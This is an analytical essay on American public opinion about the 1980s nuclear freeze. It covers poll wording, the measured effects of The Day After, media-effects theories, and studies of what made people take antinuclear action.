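### What the national polls asked

The table compares the main national results. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* (1982), The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*, Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*, and a December 1982 poll for TIME. Quotation marks show wording that these sources quote, and the rest is paraphrase.

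| Pollster and date | Question | Percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, reported March 1982 | Favours a 50 percent cut in both countries' nuclear arsenals | More than 75 |
| CBS and the *New York Times*, 1982 | Supports a freeze on both countries' arsenals at their present levels | 72 |
| The same | Supports a freeze if it would allow the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength | 30 |
| Yankelovich, October 1982 | The United States has "enough nuclear weapons to protect ourselves" | 71 |
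| Yankelovich, December 1982 | The same | 59 |
| Gallup, May 1983 | Favours a US-Soviet agreement for "an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons" | 75 of non-evangelicals, 60 of evangelicals |
| The same | Favours a unilateral freeze | 22 of the general public, 15 of evangelicals |
| The same | Does not believe the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection of their weapons | 76 of evangelicals, and a similar share of the public |

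The National Association of Evangelicals commissioned the 1983 Gallup poll because it had no data on what its members' fellow believers thought. It was the group to which Reagan had given his "evil empire" speech that March. Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in person and classed 17 percent of them as evangelicals. Combining the two groups gives an estimate for the whole country:

0.17 × 60 + 0.83 × 75 = 72 percent

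This matches the CBS/*New York Times* result from a year earlier. Most of the difference between evangelicals and others came from people without an opinion, who made up 22 percent of evangelicals and 9 percent of the rest. Opposition was almost equal, at 18 and 16 percent.

### From 72 percent to 30

Interviewers for the CBS News/New York Times surveys asked Americans about a nuclear freeze by telephone in May 1982, according to the archive record. 72% supported freezing the U.S. and Soviet arsenals at their present levels, but support fell to 30% for a freeze that would allow the Soviets an advantage.

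Presumably almost nobody who opposed an equal freeze would support one that favoured the Soviets. If so, 42 of the original 72 supporters, or 58 percent, withdrew their support because the freeze would favour the Soviets. The other 30 were willing to accept some Soviet advantage to stop the arms race. Of the people polled, they came closest to supporting a freeze by both sides unconditionally.

"Advantage" could mean a few more missiles or enough to win a war, and a person might accept the first but not the second. Mentioning a Soviet advantage also works as an argument against the freeze, because it suggests to people who had not thought about it that the Soviets might come out ahead. Pollsters could have tested how much of the fall in support came from this by asking a random half of the sample about a freeze that favoured the United States. If support had fallen there too, some people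 would probably have been reacting to any complication.

In the Gallup results, about 72 percent favoured a verifiable freeze by both countries, but only 22 percent favoured a unilateral one. At least half the public therefore supported a freeze only if the Soviets took part. Some opponents called the freeze a step toward unilateral disarmament, which most of its supporters rejected.

Inspection is more awkward for the campaign. If 72 percent favoured a verifiable freeze and about 76 percent doubted that the Soviets would allow inspection, some people must have held both views. The smallest possible overlap is:

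72 + 76 − 100 = 48 percent

Nearly half the public, and two-thirds of the freeze's supporters, wanted an agreement that they did not expect the Soviets to make possible. Jim Bell, the Gallup consultant who analysed the results, thought evangelicals had answered hypothetically, meaning that an inspected freeze would be wonderful but was unrealistic to expect.

### Shallow support or a conditional view?

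These results could mean that support for the freeze was shallow, and that people liked how it sounded but had not considered the difficulties, so they changed their minds as soon as a pollster mentioned one. They could also mean that people had believed all along that the United States should stop if the Soviets stopped too, if neither side gained an advantage, and if each could check on the other.

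Considerable evidence suggests that people had not studied the subject. Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, reviewed more than 500 opinion surveys from 1938 to 1988 and found that detailed knowledge of nuclear issues was extremely low. About twice as many people were aware of nuclear weapons as of negotiations or agreements to limit them. Graham (1986), in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, reported that about three-quarters of Americans wrongly believed the country already had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons. In 1985 only about a third had heard of the treaty that limited such defences.

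Polls on the Strategic Defense Initiative were at least as sensitive to wording as those on the freeze. Some found a majority against it, and others found as many as 75 percent in favour. People supported it when pollsters emphasised defence and rejected it when pollsters emphasised cost or nuclear weapons. Graham concluded from these polls that people answer the question a pollster asks, not the one policy experts have in mind. He also admitted that he was tempted to "manufacture a pattern of consistency" beneath contradictory answers, which is a reason to be cautious about reading a neat conditional view into the freeze polls.

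Other opinions on nuclear weapons could move quickly. The share of registered voters who thought the country had enough weapons to protect itself fell by 12 points between October and December 1982, well beyond the 4.5-point sampling error TIME gave for comparisons. In the 1983 Gallup poll, 43 percent of the public approved of how Reagan was handling nuclear arms and 34 percent disapproved, although he opposed a freeze at current levels. At least 15 percent of the public must have both approved of his handling and supported a verifiable freeze, though they may have wanted a tough negotiator to secure one.

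One argument that people's views were consistent is that the questions described different policies. A person could support the freeze that 72 percent favored and oppose one that gave the Soviets an advantage without changing her mind. Objecting to that condition would not show that her support for a freeze was shallow.

Support was also steady when the questions were similar, at 72 percent in 1982, about 72 percent in 1983, and 77 percent in the survey data Fiske reviewed. She cites work by Milburn and colleagues that found few differences in support by sex, age, income or education. But small differences between groups would be just as unsurprising if most people had been guessing, so the steadiness over time is better evidence that they weren't.

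Some of the best evidence that support for the freeze was conditional comes from its opponents. The Heritage Foundation wrote that for two decades the public had consistently opposed any agreement that left the United States inferior or relied on the Soviets to police themselves. If so, the conditions that appeared in the 1982 and 1983 polls were long-standing views rather than second thoughts about the freeze.

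Graham's review of 500 surveys found that attitudes to arms control were relatively stable and that ordinary people could make quite subtle distinctions on complicated questions, even though they paid attention only in short bursts. His case studies end in 1980, so he did not test this on the freeze. *Freezing out the public* (Entman and Rojecki, 1993) examined the freeze movement and went further than most by describing the majority view as stable and "perhaps deeply felt". The "perhaps" is appropriate because the percentage in favour does not measure how strongly people felt.

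To be consistent, anyone who would reject a freeze that favoured the Soviets, and who thought the Soviets were already ahead, should also have rejected a freeze at present levels. According to *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*, the public in the late 1970s saw the United States as militarily inferior and likely to fall further behind. By the early 1980s there were some signs that people thought it was recovering, and the Chicago Council's 1982 survey credited Reagan with making Americans feel more secure. Unless people thought the recovery was large, many of the 72 percent had probably not applied their own condition to the proposed freeze.

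To tell whether people's opinions on the freeze were shallow or conditional, researchers would have needed a panel study that included all the freeze questions and one about which side was ahead. People with shallow opinions would often have contradicted themselves between interviews, while those with conditional opinions would have given stable answers and changed their support mainly when their beliefs about the Soviets changed.

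The evidence suggests that most Americans had firm general principles but only a vague idea of whether the freeze met them. Opponents could therefore weaken support for the freeze by disputing the facts. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, argued that freezing at once would invite a nuclear attack. Lowenthal and Freedman found no definitive answer to which side was ahead, since the Soviets had more launchers and more total explosive power while the Americans had more warheads and more accurate missiles. Persuading people that a freeze would leave the Soviets ahead would have turned many supporters against it without changing their principles.

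### What people thought of the campaigners

Opponents also attacked the campaign's leaders. In October 1982 Reagan suggested that the sincere, honest people in the movement were not the ones who inspired it. The next month, in remarks printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, he said there was "no question about foreign agents" being sent to help instigate the movement and keep it going.

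Forsberg replied that the president had accused the Soviets only of trying to infiltrate the campaign. The president's main source seemed to be a *Reader's Digest* article. One of its three specific allegations was that the campaign had held its founding meeting a month after the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, mentioned a freeze in a speech. The timing is poor evidence of Soviet control, because Forsberg had already begun circulating her proposal in 1980.

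Moscow tried to associate itself with the movement. Lowenthal and Freedman describe extensive and favourable coverage in the Soviet press, and Brezhnev proposed his own freeze in May 1982. Critics could cite this, but it shows only that the Soviet government saw an advantage in the campaign, not that Moscow ran it.

Many voters accepted Reagan's accusation against the freeze movement. In a telephone poll of 1,019 registered voters on 8 and 9 December 1982, Yankelovich, Skelly and White found that 39 percent agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. TIME, which commissioned the poll, called Reagan's contention totally unsupported. The poll also found that 32 percent saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, and 54 percent thought it mostly involved people who had often taken part in protests before.

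These figures probably overstate how many people were firmly suspicious of the campaign. Survey respondents without a firm opinion tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads out, especially ones they have recently heard from the president. Calling the leaders "duped" is also milder than calling them disloyal, since it implies they meant well. And someone can think a movement consists mostly of experienced protesters without thinking any worse of its proposal.

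Distrust of the leaders doesn't seem to have reduced support for the freeze itself, which was about as high in May 1983 as in May 1982, before Reagan made his accusations. If 72 percent favoured the freeze and 39 percent thought its leaders had been duped, at least 11 percent held both views, and the true overlap was probably much larger. The calculation is rough because it combines different polls and populations, but it means that some Americans supported the freeze while distrusting its leaders.

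### Whether the campaign created the support

The campaign made the freeze famous, but the preference behind it was probably older. The Congressional Research Service reported on 10 March 1982 that over three-quarters of Americans favoured halving both countries' arsenals. That was three months before the New York march and eight months before the state referendums. Halving the arsenals would have gone considerably further than a freeze, so people did not need the campaign's specific proposal to want limits on nuclear weapons.

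Fiske, citing the political scientist Everett Ladd, reports that support for a mutual freeze had held firm since 1945. Ladd must have relied partly on questions about other agreements, because Forsberg made her proposal much later. The basic idea was older, though. In the 1960s the United States proposed a partial freeze on nuclear delivery vehicles, and the Soviet government refused because it feared being stuck in second place.

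The Chicago Council found no significant change between 1978 and 1982 in Americans' answers to 11 of 13 questions about foreign-policy priorities. People wanted both peace and strength throughout, which fits support for a conditional freeze fairly well. In four earlier arms-control debates, Graham found no evidence that opinions spread from experts and activists to the general public. People formed their views in response to events they learned about through the media.

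The campaign may still have had some effect on opinion. Campaigners had been working since 1980, and by March 1982 more than a million people had endorsed a freeze in local and state votes, so the Gallup poll was not a clean pre-campaign baseline. Without an identically worded question from, say, both 1979 and 1982, nobody can know whether the campaign added 5 or even 10 points to support.

The long history of support also makes fear a weaker explanation for it. If most Americans already wanted a mutual halt when they were less afraid, their fear in 1982 cannot be the main reason they told pollsters they wanted one. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the main force behind the movement was a growing awareness of the dangers of nuclear war and a belief that it was becoming more likely, which may well explain why people marched and collected signatures in 1982.

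The campaign clearly gave this preference a name and something to vote for. Voters who had wanted an end to the arms race for years could now sign a petition calling for one. Lowenthal and Freedman note that the Reagan administration was slow to offer its own arms-control proposal, and that freeze supporters set out to fill the gap. By late 1982, supporters had organised efforts in all 50 states and in a majority of congressional districts.

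## Why policy opinion barely moved, and whether any message backfired

Support for a mutual freeze was still between 70 and 80 percent at the end of 1983, about where it had been in the spring of 1982, even though Americans had by then been exposed to the freeze campaign, Carl Sagan's warnings and *The Day After*. The warnings may not have affected what people wanted from their government, or they may have had an effect that the polls missed or that other messages offset. Some people may even have moved in the opposite direction. Most of the evidence concerns *The Day After*, because researchers surveyed its audience.

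### How small a change the polls could find

Suppose a pollster questions 500 people before a film and 500 others after it, and 80 percent support a freeze at the start. Even if the film changes nobody's mind, the two results will differ by luck. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

By the usual 5 percent standard, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points. But if the film really did change opinion by 5 points, luck would push the measured difference below that line about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a real change, the pollster needs it to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

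(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.53 = 7.1 points

A large shift in policy opinion is a lot to expect from one evening's television. In *What Moves Public Opinion?* (1987), Page, Shapiro and Dempsey compared 80 pairs of identically worded policy questions that pollsters had asked an average of three months apart, and found an average change of about 5 points.

Most of the real samples were worse. With 510 interviews before the film and 418 after, and support at 77 percent, Adams and colleagues could reliably detect only a change of at least 8 points or so, and had about a 30 percent chance of detecting a real 4-point change. On a similar yes-or-no question, the Knoxville samples of 92 and 232 could have reliably shown only a change of at least 15 points or so, and a comparison of 63 student viewers with 316 non-viewers only a gap of at least 16 or so. Overpeck also cites a George Washington University poll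 as showing no change in freeze support, but it is probably the same survey Adams and colleagues reported, since Adams worked there, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation.

Polls that include non-viewers further dilute the measured effect. Overpeck says more than half of American adults watched the film. If half the people in the second poll had seen it and only they changed, a 7-point change overall would require a 14-point change among viewers.

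A panel study's advantage depends on how consistently people answer. Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, estimated from a 1980 election panel that about 40 percent of the variation in people's answers on policy issues was random noise. With that much noise, a panel of 500 could reliably detect a change of about 4.6 points.

The number of studies partly makes up for their small size. Fiske's review covered thirteen research teams, and none found an effect on policy preferences. If each team had a 30 percent chance of detecting a real 4-point change, all thirteen would miss it about 1 percent of the time. If each had a 10 percent chance, which is more realistic for the small student samples, all thirteen would miss it about a quarter of the time. The teams also shared some weaknesses, such as starting after the publicity had begun, so their agreement is weaker evidence than these calculations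 suggest. Together, the studies make a large change very unlikely but cannot rule out one of 2 or 3 points. A pollster would need about 2,800 people in each poll to detect a 3-point change reliably.

### How much room opinion had to move

A ceiling effect would make even a persuasive film look weak. If 77 percent already supported a freeze, *The Day After* had to persuade about a third of the rest to raise support by 8 points, the smallest change that Adams and colleagues could reliably detect. Some of the remaining 23 percent had no opinion, but many were committed opponents.

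The ceiling helps to explain why the film did not change opinion on the freeze, but not why it also had no effect on questions where opinion had more room to move. Only 22 percent of Americans had favoured a unilateral freeze in May 1983, yet the film did not weaken opposition to unilateral disarmament. Fiske also found no effect on views about defence spending, even though those views had changed a great deal in the preceding five years.

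People could also have come to care more about a freeze they already supported, which a yes-or-no question would not record. Six months after the broadcast, a high-school senior told the *New York Times* that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote, and that the film probably had something to do with it. Another student said he and his friends thought the film was a "flop". To find out, pollsters would have had to ask people how strongly they held their views, both before and after the film.

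### Whether publicity hid the effect

Page and colleagues criticised studies that compare people who follow the media with people who don't, because nearly everyone hears what the media broadcast, directly or from others. For example, Schofield and Pavelchak found more pessimism among both viewers and non-viewers of *The Day After*.

This explains why viewers and non-viewers might not differ, but not why national support for the freeze hardly changed. If the publicity had persuaded both groups, national support should have risen. Fiske's 77 percent is 5 points higher than the 72 percent of earlier polls, but it comes from different survey data, so the difference is poor evidence of persuasion. Two identically worded polls from September and December 1983 would be a fair test, though the Korean airliner and the failed missile talks would complicate that comparison too.

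### A warning without a policy

Page and colleagues list five conditions that new information must meet to change what people want from government. People must receive it and understand it. It must be clearly relevant to judging policies, conflict with what they already believe, and be credible.

*The Day After* clearly met the first two conditions but was much weaker on relevance. Learning that farmers could not replant contaminated fields gave viewers a better idea of what a war would do, but no new reason to think a freeze would prevent one better than deterrence would. The film's main message also did not conflict with what most people believed. Two days after the broadcast, Reagan said "it didn't say anything we didn't already know", and the polls on survival roughly supported him.

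No study of the film tested this explanation by randomly assigning people to see the film alone, the film followed by an argument for a freeze, or the argument alone. If the film made the argument more persuasive in such an experiment, the missing proposal would be an important part of why policy opinion barely moved.

A television series with the opposite politics also left opinion almost unchanged. In *Amerika*, broadcast in February 1987, Soviet troops occupy the United States under a United Nations flag. According to EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank, Adams found that 49 percent of his sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50 percent of those he questioned again thought so afterwards. This is one question about one series, but it suggests that even fiction with an obvious villain may do little to change political opinions.

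### Prior beliefs and the official interpretation

Some viewers judged the film by what they already thought. The *MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour* followed two families, the Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, and the Levys, who supported deterrence. Gene Levy said that because he thought the film was propaganda, it had not changed his opinion. The Bartons called it a slap in the face to people who had been complacent. Overpeck points out that both families thought the film opposed deterrence and disagreed only about whether that was a good thing. Neither family could point to a particular part of the film that supported or undermined their view.

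Both families had already joined demonstrations about nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to how less committed viewers reacted. If prior beliefs were the main reason average opinion barely changed, a panel should show supporters and opponents of the freeze moving apart, or at least becoming more certain. Adams and colleagues found that controlling for party made little difference, but this is a weak test because it does not show whether Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions.

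The administration also gave viewers a way to accept the film's message without changing their view of Reagan's policy. Kevin Hopkins, a White House aide who had seen the film and thought it powerful, sent a memo to Reagan's counsellor Edwin Meese. He recommended that Reagan speak about the issue before the film aired, perhaps in a five-minute televised address. He wanted the White House to minimise any damage or "take advantage of the film" to promote national security.

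George Shultz made much the same argument on *Viewpoint*. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable, then said that the United States had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them, and that the administration wanted to reduce their numbers. Reagan likewise said that the horror of nuclear war was the reason for his policies. Neither man disputed anything in the film, so a viewer could believe both the film and Shultz.

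Shultz's effect would be hard to measure. He came on at the start of the discussion, which left researchers almost no time to question viewers who had seen the film but not heard him. Viewers who switched off before he spoke may have differed from those who stayed. An experiment that showed some people the film with his interview and others the film alone would provide much better evidence.

### Minimal effects and opposing messages

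An older explanation is that the mass media rarely change political opinions. This "minimal effects" view came largely from Paul Lazarsfeld and his Columbia University colleagues' studies of presidential campaigns in the 1940s. In their study of the 1940 election in an Ohio county, only 8 percent of voters changed their minds between May and November. Bartels writes that later studies mostly produced similar results, even after television arrived.

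On this view, the surveys of *The Day After* found nothing unusual. But the evidence for minimal effects was weaker than the view's popularity suggested. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) cite the criticism that the Columbia data only partly supported it. Bartels found that researchers had understated the effects of television news, in some cases by as much as half, because they ignored errors in people's answers. After he corrected for those errors, regular viewing made an average difference of about 3 to 6 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the kind of opinion. Pollock (2014) describes how the field had moved from minimal effects to massive ones and might be moving back. Pollock also notes the political scientist John Zaller's warning that many media studies were too small to find effects.

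Zaller offered a different explanation of stable opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. They put an answer together when someone asks, mostly from the ideas that come most readily to mind. In his Receive-Accept-Sample model, people first receive a message, meaning that they come across it and understand it. They then accept or reject it, and when a pollster calls, they answer from a sample of the ideas they have accepted.

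According to *Testing the RAS Model*, a paper on Canada's 1988 election, the first two steps follow different logics. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to receive a message. They are also the best at recognising when it conflicts with their politics, as *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains, and so the most likely to resist it. An invented example shows the result among people whose politics incline them against a message:

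| Attention to politics | Receive it | Accept it, if received | Change their minds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Middle | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People who pay moderate attention to politics change their opinions most, because the least attentive seldom hear the message and the most attentive reject it. *The Day After* was unusual because it also reached people who normally ignored politics, so by this logic they should have changed most. Less-educated viewers did report larger increases in worry and in thinking about nuclear war, but the studies found no matching change in their policy views. Perhaps this is because viewers could readily see the horror of nuclear war as a reason for either a freeze or deterrence.

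*Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) extended the model to two opposing streams of messages, whose relative intensity varies over time. This shows how overall opinion can stay the same while individuals change their minds. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people support a freeze. A film wins over 40 of the 200 others (one in five), while officials persuade 40 of the 800 supporters (one in twenty) that a freeze would be dangerous. Support stays at 80 percent, although 80 people have changed sides. With support this high, the film has to win over non-supporters at four times the rate that officials win over supporters to keep support level.

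Researchers could detect these movements with a panel, but not just by counting the people who changed their answers. If answers were as noisy as Bartels found, about 130 of the 1,000 might answer differently at the second interview even if nobody had changed their mind. Researchers would need to show that the people who moved toward a freeze had mostly heard one side and those who moved away had mostly heard the other.

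Zaller's model, unlike the minimal-effects view, predicts that opinion will move when one side dominates the news, and there are signs that it sometimes did. The share of voters who thought the country had enough nuclear weapons fell by 12 points in late 1982, while Reagan was attacking the freeze campaign. Other events could explain that fall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the media could not move opinion on nuclear weapons.

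Zaller later thought his book had overstated leaders' influence. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) gives fear of communism as an example of an attitude that politicians can sometimes change but often leave alone. Distrust of the Soviet Union may have limited what either side could achieve in 1983, since Reagan did not need to create it and *The Day After* did little to reduce it.

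Opposing messages and the film's lack of policy content seem to me the most convincing explanations, because they could apply to every policy question, not only the freeze. The ceiling on freeze support and the small samples probably also hid some modest changes. None of the studies measured how much each factor contributed.

### Whether any message backfired

To show a boomerang effect, a researcher has to find that people who received a message moved away from its aim, compared with similar people who did not receive it. A ceiling effect would not have hidden such a shift, because support for the freeze had plenty of room to fall. But Adams and colleagues had a sample so small that a result of no change is compatible with a loss or a gain of 5 points.

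A small fall in support would not necessarily be a backlash either. Page and colleagues found that support for a policy dropped by an average of 2.7 points between the first poll and the second. They think this happens because pollsters tend to ask about an idea when it is new and popular, before doubts about it have had much coverage.

In a poll reported by *Time*, more people supported Reagan's nuclear policies after the film and fewer thought war likely. This is the result that sounds most like a backlash, but Overpeck mentions it in one sentence, without the size of the change, the number of people questioned or the wording of the questions. Adams and colleagues found no such change in views on arms on the night of the film. Without more detail, the *Time* poll is weak evidence that the film increased support for Reagan's policies.

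In the poll by Adams and colleagues, the share of respondents who declined to say whether Reagan or Walter Mondale was more likely to bring war rose by 11 points. This was the only change that helped Reagan and was probably too large to be chance. The director had wanted the film to discredit Reagan, so in that sense it may have backfired. But people who stop blaming a president for the danger of war do not necessarily start to support his weapons programme. Those who declined to choose may have followed Shultz in treating nuclear war as a danger that both parties wanted to prevent.

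In the student study by Steyaert and colleagues, the people who became more favourable to nuclear warfare were those who had not seen the film, whereas a backfire from watching it would have appeared among those who had. The publicity could have backfired instead, since students who skipped the film might still have heard Jerry Falwell and William F. Buckley attack it, but chance is the likelier explanation. Steyaert and colleagues thought two other studies, one of them by Schofield and Pavelchak, gave their result some support, though most did not. They also used several kinds of attitude scale, which made a false positive more likely. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated items at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive.

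Among the experiments described so far, only Ingram's 2023 survey had a reversed result. Americans who weren't Democrats were slightly more likely to support a nuclear strike if they had seen the nuclear winter infographics, but the difference was about three people, far too few to show a real effect.

Page and colleagues also found that opinion tended to move against the positions interest groups took on television news. This could be a backlash against pressure groups such as the freeze campaign. But groups may also protest most when opinion is already moving against them, which would produce the same correlation. Support for the freeze held steady through 1982 and 1983, when the campaign was most visible.

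Reactance is even harder to find in these studies. Gene Levy's wife, Helene, called the film "a psychological warfare tactic" meant to condition Americans to disarm, which is how someone who felt pushed might describe it. However, she already supported deterrence, so her anger shows that she resisted the message, not that she changed her opinion. A proper test would involve asking viewers whether they felt manipulated, then checking whether those who did moved further toward deterrence than similar people who had not watched. None of the surveys of the film appears to have included such a test.

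## What made people act: fear, efficacy and protection motivation

More than 70 percent of Americans told pollsters they wanted a nuclear freeze, but according to Fiske, the typical person did not write to a politician, give money to an antinuclear group or even sign a petition. The few who did act held only somewhat stronger opinions than everyone else, so opinion alone doesn't explain why they acted. Psychologists looked instead at how threatened people felt and whether they thought they could do anything about it.

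### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers set out the main theory in 1975, in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*. He argued that a fear appeal changes attitudes through the judgements it leads people to make. Three judgements mattered in this first version: how bad the danger is, how likely it is, and whether the recommended action would reduce it. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, added a fourth, whether the person is able to carry out the action. The theory also takes account of what acting would cost. In outline:

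threat appraisal = perceived severity and perceived likelihood

coping appraisal = response efficacy and self-efficacy, less the cost of acting

intention to act = the result of both appraisals

In the original version, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Protection motivation theory*, the three judgements multiply. Take an invented case, with each judgement scored from 0 to 1. A woman is almost certain that a nuclear war would kill her family (0.9) and thinks there is an even chance of one (0.5), but she has little faith that a freeze petition would help (0.1). Her motivation to sign is:

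0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045

A film about the aftermath convinces her that the war would be as bad as anything could be, which raises the first number to 1 and her motivation from 0.045 to 0.05. If a campaigner had instead raised her faith in the petition to 0.3, her motivation would have tripled from 0.045 to 0.135.

A frightened person who has little faith in the remedy may try to reduce the fear instead of the danger, for example by switching off the news. The later extended parallel process model calls this "fear control" and the alternative "danger control". *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy* (2021) illustrates danger control with someone who keeps her distance from others because she thinks Covid-19 is a serious threat to her and social distancing is an easy and effective protection.

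Maddux and Rogers tested their version on 153 student smokers, who read invented essays about smoking and health. The essays varied the probability and seriousness of disease, how much quitting would help, and how able the reader was to quit. Smokers were more willing to stop when the essay made disease seem likely, quitting seem effective, or success seem within their power. The summary of results lists no such effect for seriousness. The National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) describes a review that did find a small link between severity and people's intentions to take health precautions. *The Day After* and the nuclear winter campaign mostly emphasized how severe a nuclear war would be, which may be the belief least likely to make people act.

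The National Cancer Institute also leaves open how the judgements combine. If they add rather than multiply, the film would increase the woman's motivation by the same amount whatever she thought of the petition.

### Why a petition is different from giving up smoking

A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, and nobody else can do it for her. A person who writes to the president about nuclear weapons changes almost nothing by herself. Suppose a million letters would lower the chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years from 20 to 19 percent, and that each letter contributes equally. One letter then lowers the chance by:

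0.01 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000001, or one in 100 million

She would also get nearly all the benefit of the other 999,999 letters if she stayed at home. So she can believe that a freeze would work, and that a big enough campaign could win one, but have no selfish reason to join it.

Fiske would not call inactive people irrational, because it makes sense to worry little and do nothing if they are right that their efforts would have no consequences. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, also traced inaction to the sense that individual action does not matter. They concluded that teaching people about the danger would achieve little without also giving them a sense of personal efficacy.

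Someone who counts other people's lives has more reason to act. If the war would kill 100 million people, a letter that lowers its chance by one in 100 million saves one life on average, which is well worth the price of a stamp. Protection motivation theory leaves out this concern for others because it deals with the desire to protect oneself.

In *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992) surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. On both issues, activists stood out for the threat they perceived, their knowledge and their confidence in particular tactics, but also for their sense of moral responsibility and the influence of people around them.

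### The theory applied to nuclear war

Wolf, Gregory and Stephan (1986) used protection motivation theory to predict whether people intended to take action against nuclear war. Fiske, who read the study before publication, reports that people who thought a war would be both terrible and likely were more inclined to become involved. So were people who felt politically capable and believed that political action works. The theory predicts both results.

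Fiske describes the link between political efficacy and intention, which Schofield and Pavelchak also found, as "substantial by social science standards", but gives no figure. A study by Kanofsky found a correlation of 0.31 between people's belief in their own efficacy and their antinuclear behaviour. This means efficacy accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in behaviour between people (0.31 squared), so it is a useful but limited clue to who will act.

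The results Fiske reports from Wolf and colleagues concern people's intentions, and they don't show that either belief caused those intentions. Someone already planning to join a march may exaggerate the danger of nuclear war and the value of marching. Schofield and Pavelchak's household survey also fits the theory poorly, because people felt less effective after *The Day After* but intended to do more. Perhaps the greater sense of threat outweighed the loss of confidence, which could happen if the two judgements add together. The survey result is harder to explain if they multiply, unless the sense of threat grew by a larger proportion than confidence shrank.

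### Activists and survivalists

Tyler and McGraw (1983) compared antinuclear activists with survivalists, who prepared to live through a war, and with the general public. The table combines accounts of their findings from Fiske and from *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986).

| Belief or feeling | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of nuclear war | Higher than the public's estimate | Relatively high |
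| Can anyone prevent it? | Yes | No |
| Can one survive it? | No | Yes |
| Worry about it | More than the public | Little reported |
| Control over one's own life | High | Low |
| Who is responsible for the danger | Governments cause it, and citizens have a duty to prevent it | Historical forces |

Both groups thought war was fairly likely, and each responded in the way it thought would work. A survivalist with no faith in politics could still believe that his cellar would protect him. This is good evidence that people need to believe in a particular remedy before they act on it. It also shows that a successful warning could lead people to opposite actions. After seeing a frightening film, one viewer might join a peace group and another might store tinned food.

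Activists also thought about nuclear war more than other people did, though Fiske puts this at only several minutes a day. They pictured it more concretely, imagining screaming people and miles of rubble, while others imagined general ruin. In her view, the salience of nuclear war makes people more likely to act in whatever direction they already lean. It cannot by itself explain why someone leans towards disarmament or a shelter.

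### Confidence in what, exactly?

Researchers measured efficacy in several ways, and their results depended on the measure they used. Schatz (1991) reviewed the findings in *Perceptions of efficacy and socio-political activism*.

| Belief | Type of action studied | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens to me depends on what I do | Social and political activism of all kinds | Of 30 studies, 19 found no link, five a positive one, four a negative one, and two contradicted themselves |
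| I can influence what government does | Antinuclear activism | Of five studies, three found a positive link, one found it only in a pilot, and one found none |
| Action can reduce the threat of nuclear war | Antinuclear activism | Of eight studies, five found a positive link, two had mixed results, and one found none |

Beliefs predicted an action more reliably the more closely they matched it. Survivalists, for example, felt little control over their lives in general but still built shelters.

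Fox and Schofield (1989) found no correlation between general political efficacy and antinuclear activism, but people who thought they could reduce the threat of nuclear war were more likely to later sign a petition for bilateral disarmament. This is better evidence than most because the researchers measured the belief first and then recorded an action rather than an intention. The more confident people may still have differed in other ways, such as their politics.

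Schatz then surveyed 390 students, 130 of whom answered questions about activism against nuclear war. He distinguished the belief that people can influence events from the belief that "I" can influence them. Across his questions, students agreed more readily with the impersonal version, as the arithmetic of the million letters would suggest, but only the personal version distinguished the activists well. Students who felt they could personally reduce the threat of nuclear war had been more active against it, and this belief predicted their activity better than a belief that they could influence the government.

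Each of these comparisons used groups of only 32 to 34 students, so the differences are uncertain. The students had also done very little about either issue. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (more than 20 times in six months), their antinuclear activity averaged 1.38, and their activity to protect their university's funding averaged 1.68. The Cold War was ending by then, and the students had already lost courses to the budget cuts, which may help explain the difference. Still, the ranking suggests that people don't simply act most on the worst danger.

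### The study in which efficacy made no difference

Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000), in *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism*, asked participants about their antinuclear attitudes, the support they expected from others, their sense of efficacy and what they intended to do, then gave them several opportunities to act. Attitudes predicted both intentions and actions, while efficacy and expected support predicted neither.

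The researchers offered people real chances to act, which gives the study an advantage over surveys that rely on people's memories of what they did. But the actions on offer may have been too easy for efficacy to matter much. Signing something that a researcher puts in front of you takes a minute and requires little faith that it will work, whereas giving up every Tuesday evening for a year probably requires a good deal. People who care strongly about disarmament may also tend to think it achievable, which would leave efficacy little to explain once the regression had accounted for attitudes. Even if either explanation is right, the result still counts against the strong claim that nobody acts without a sense of efficacy.

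### An experiment with fear

Most of these studies measured beliefs people already had. McClenney and Neiss (1989) instead gave people different messages about nuclear arms control. One kind aimed to frighten, another to build a sense of efficacy, and a third only to inform. The researchers then looked at what people remembered and whether they took political action.

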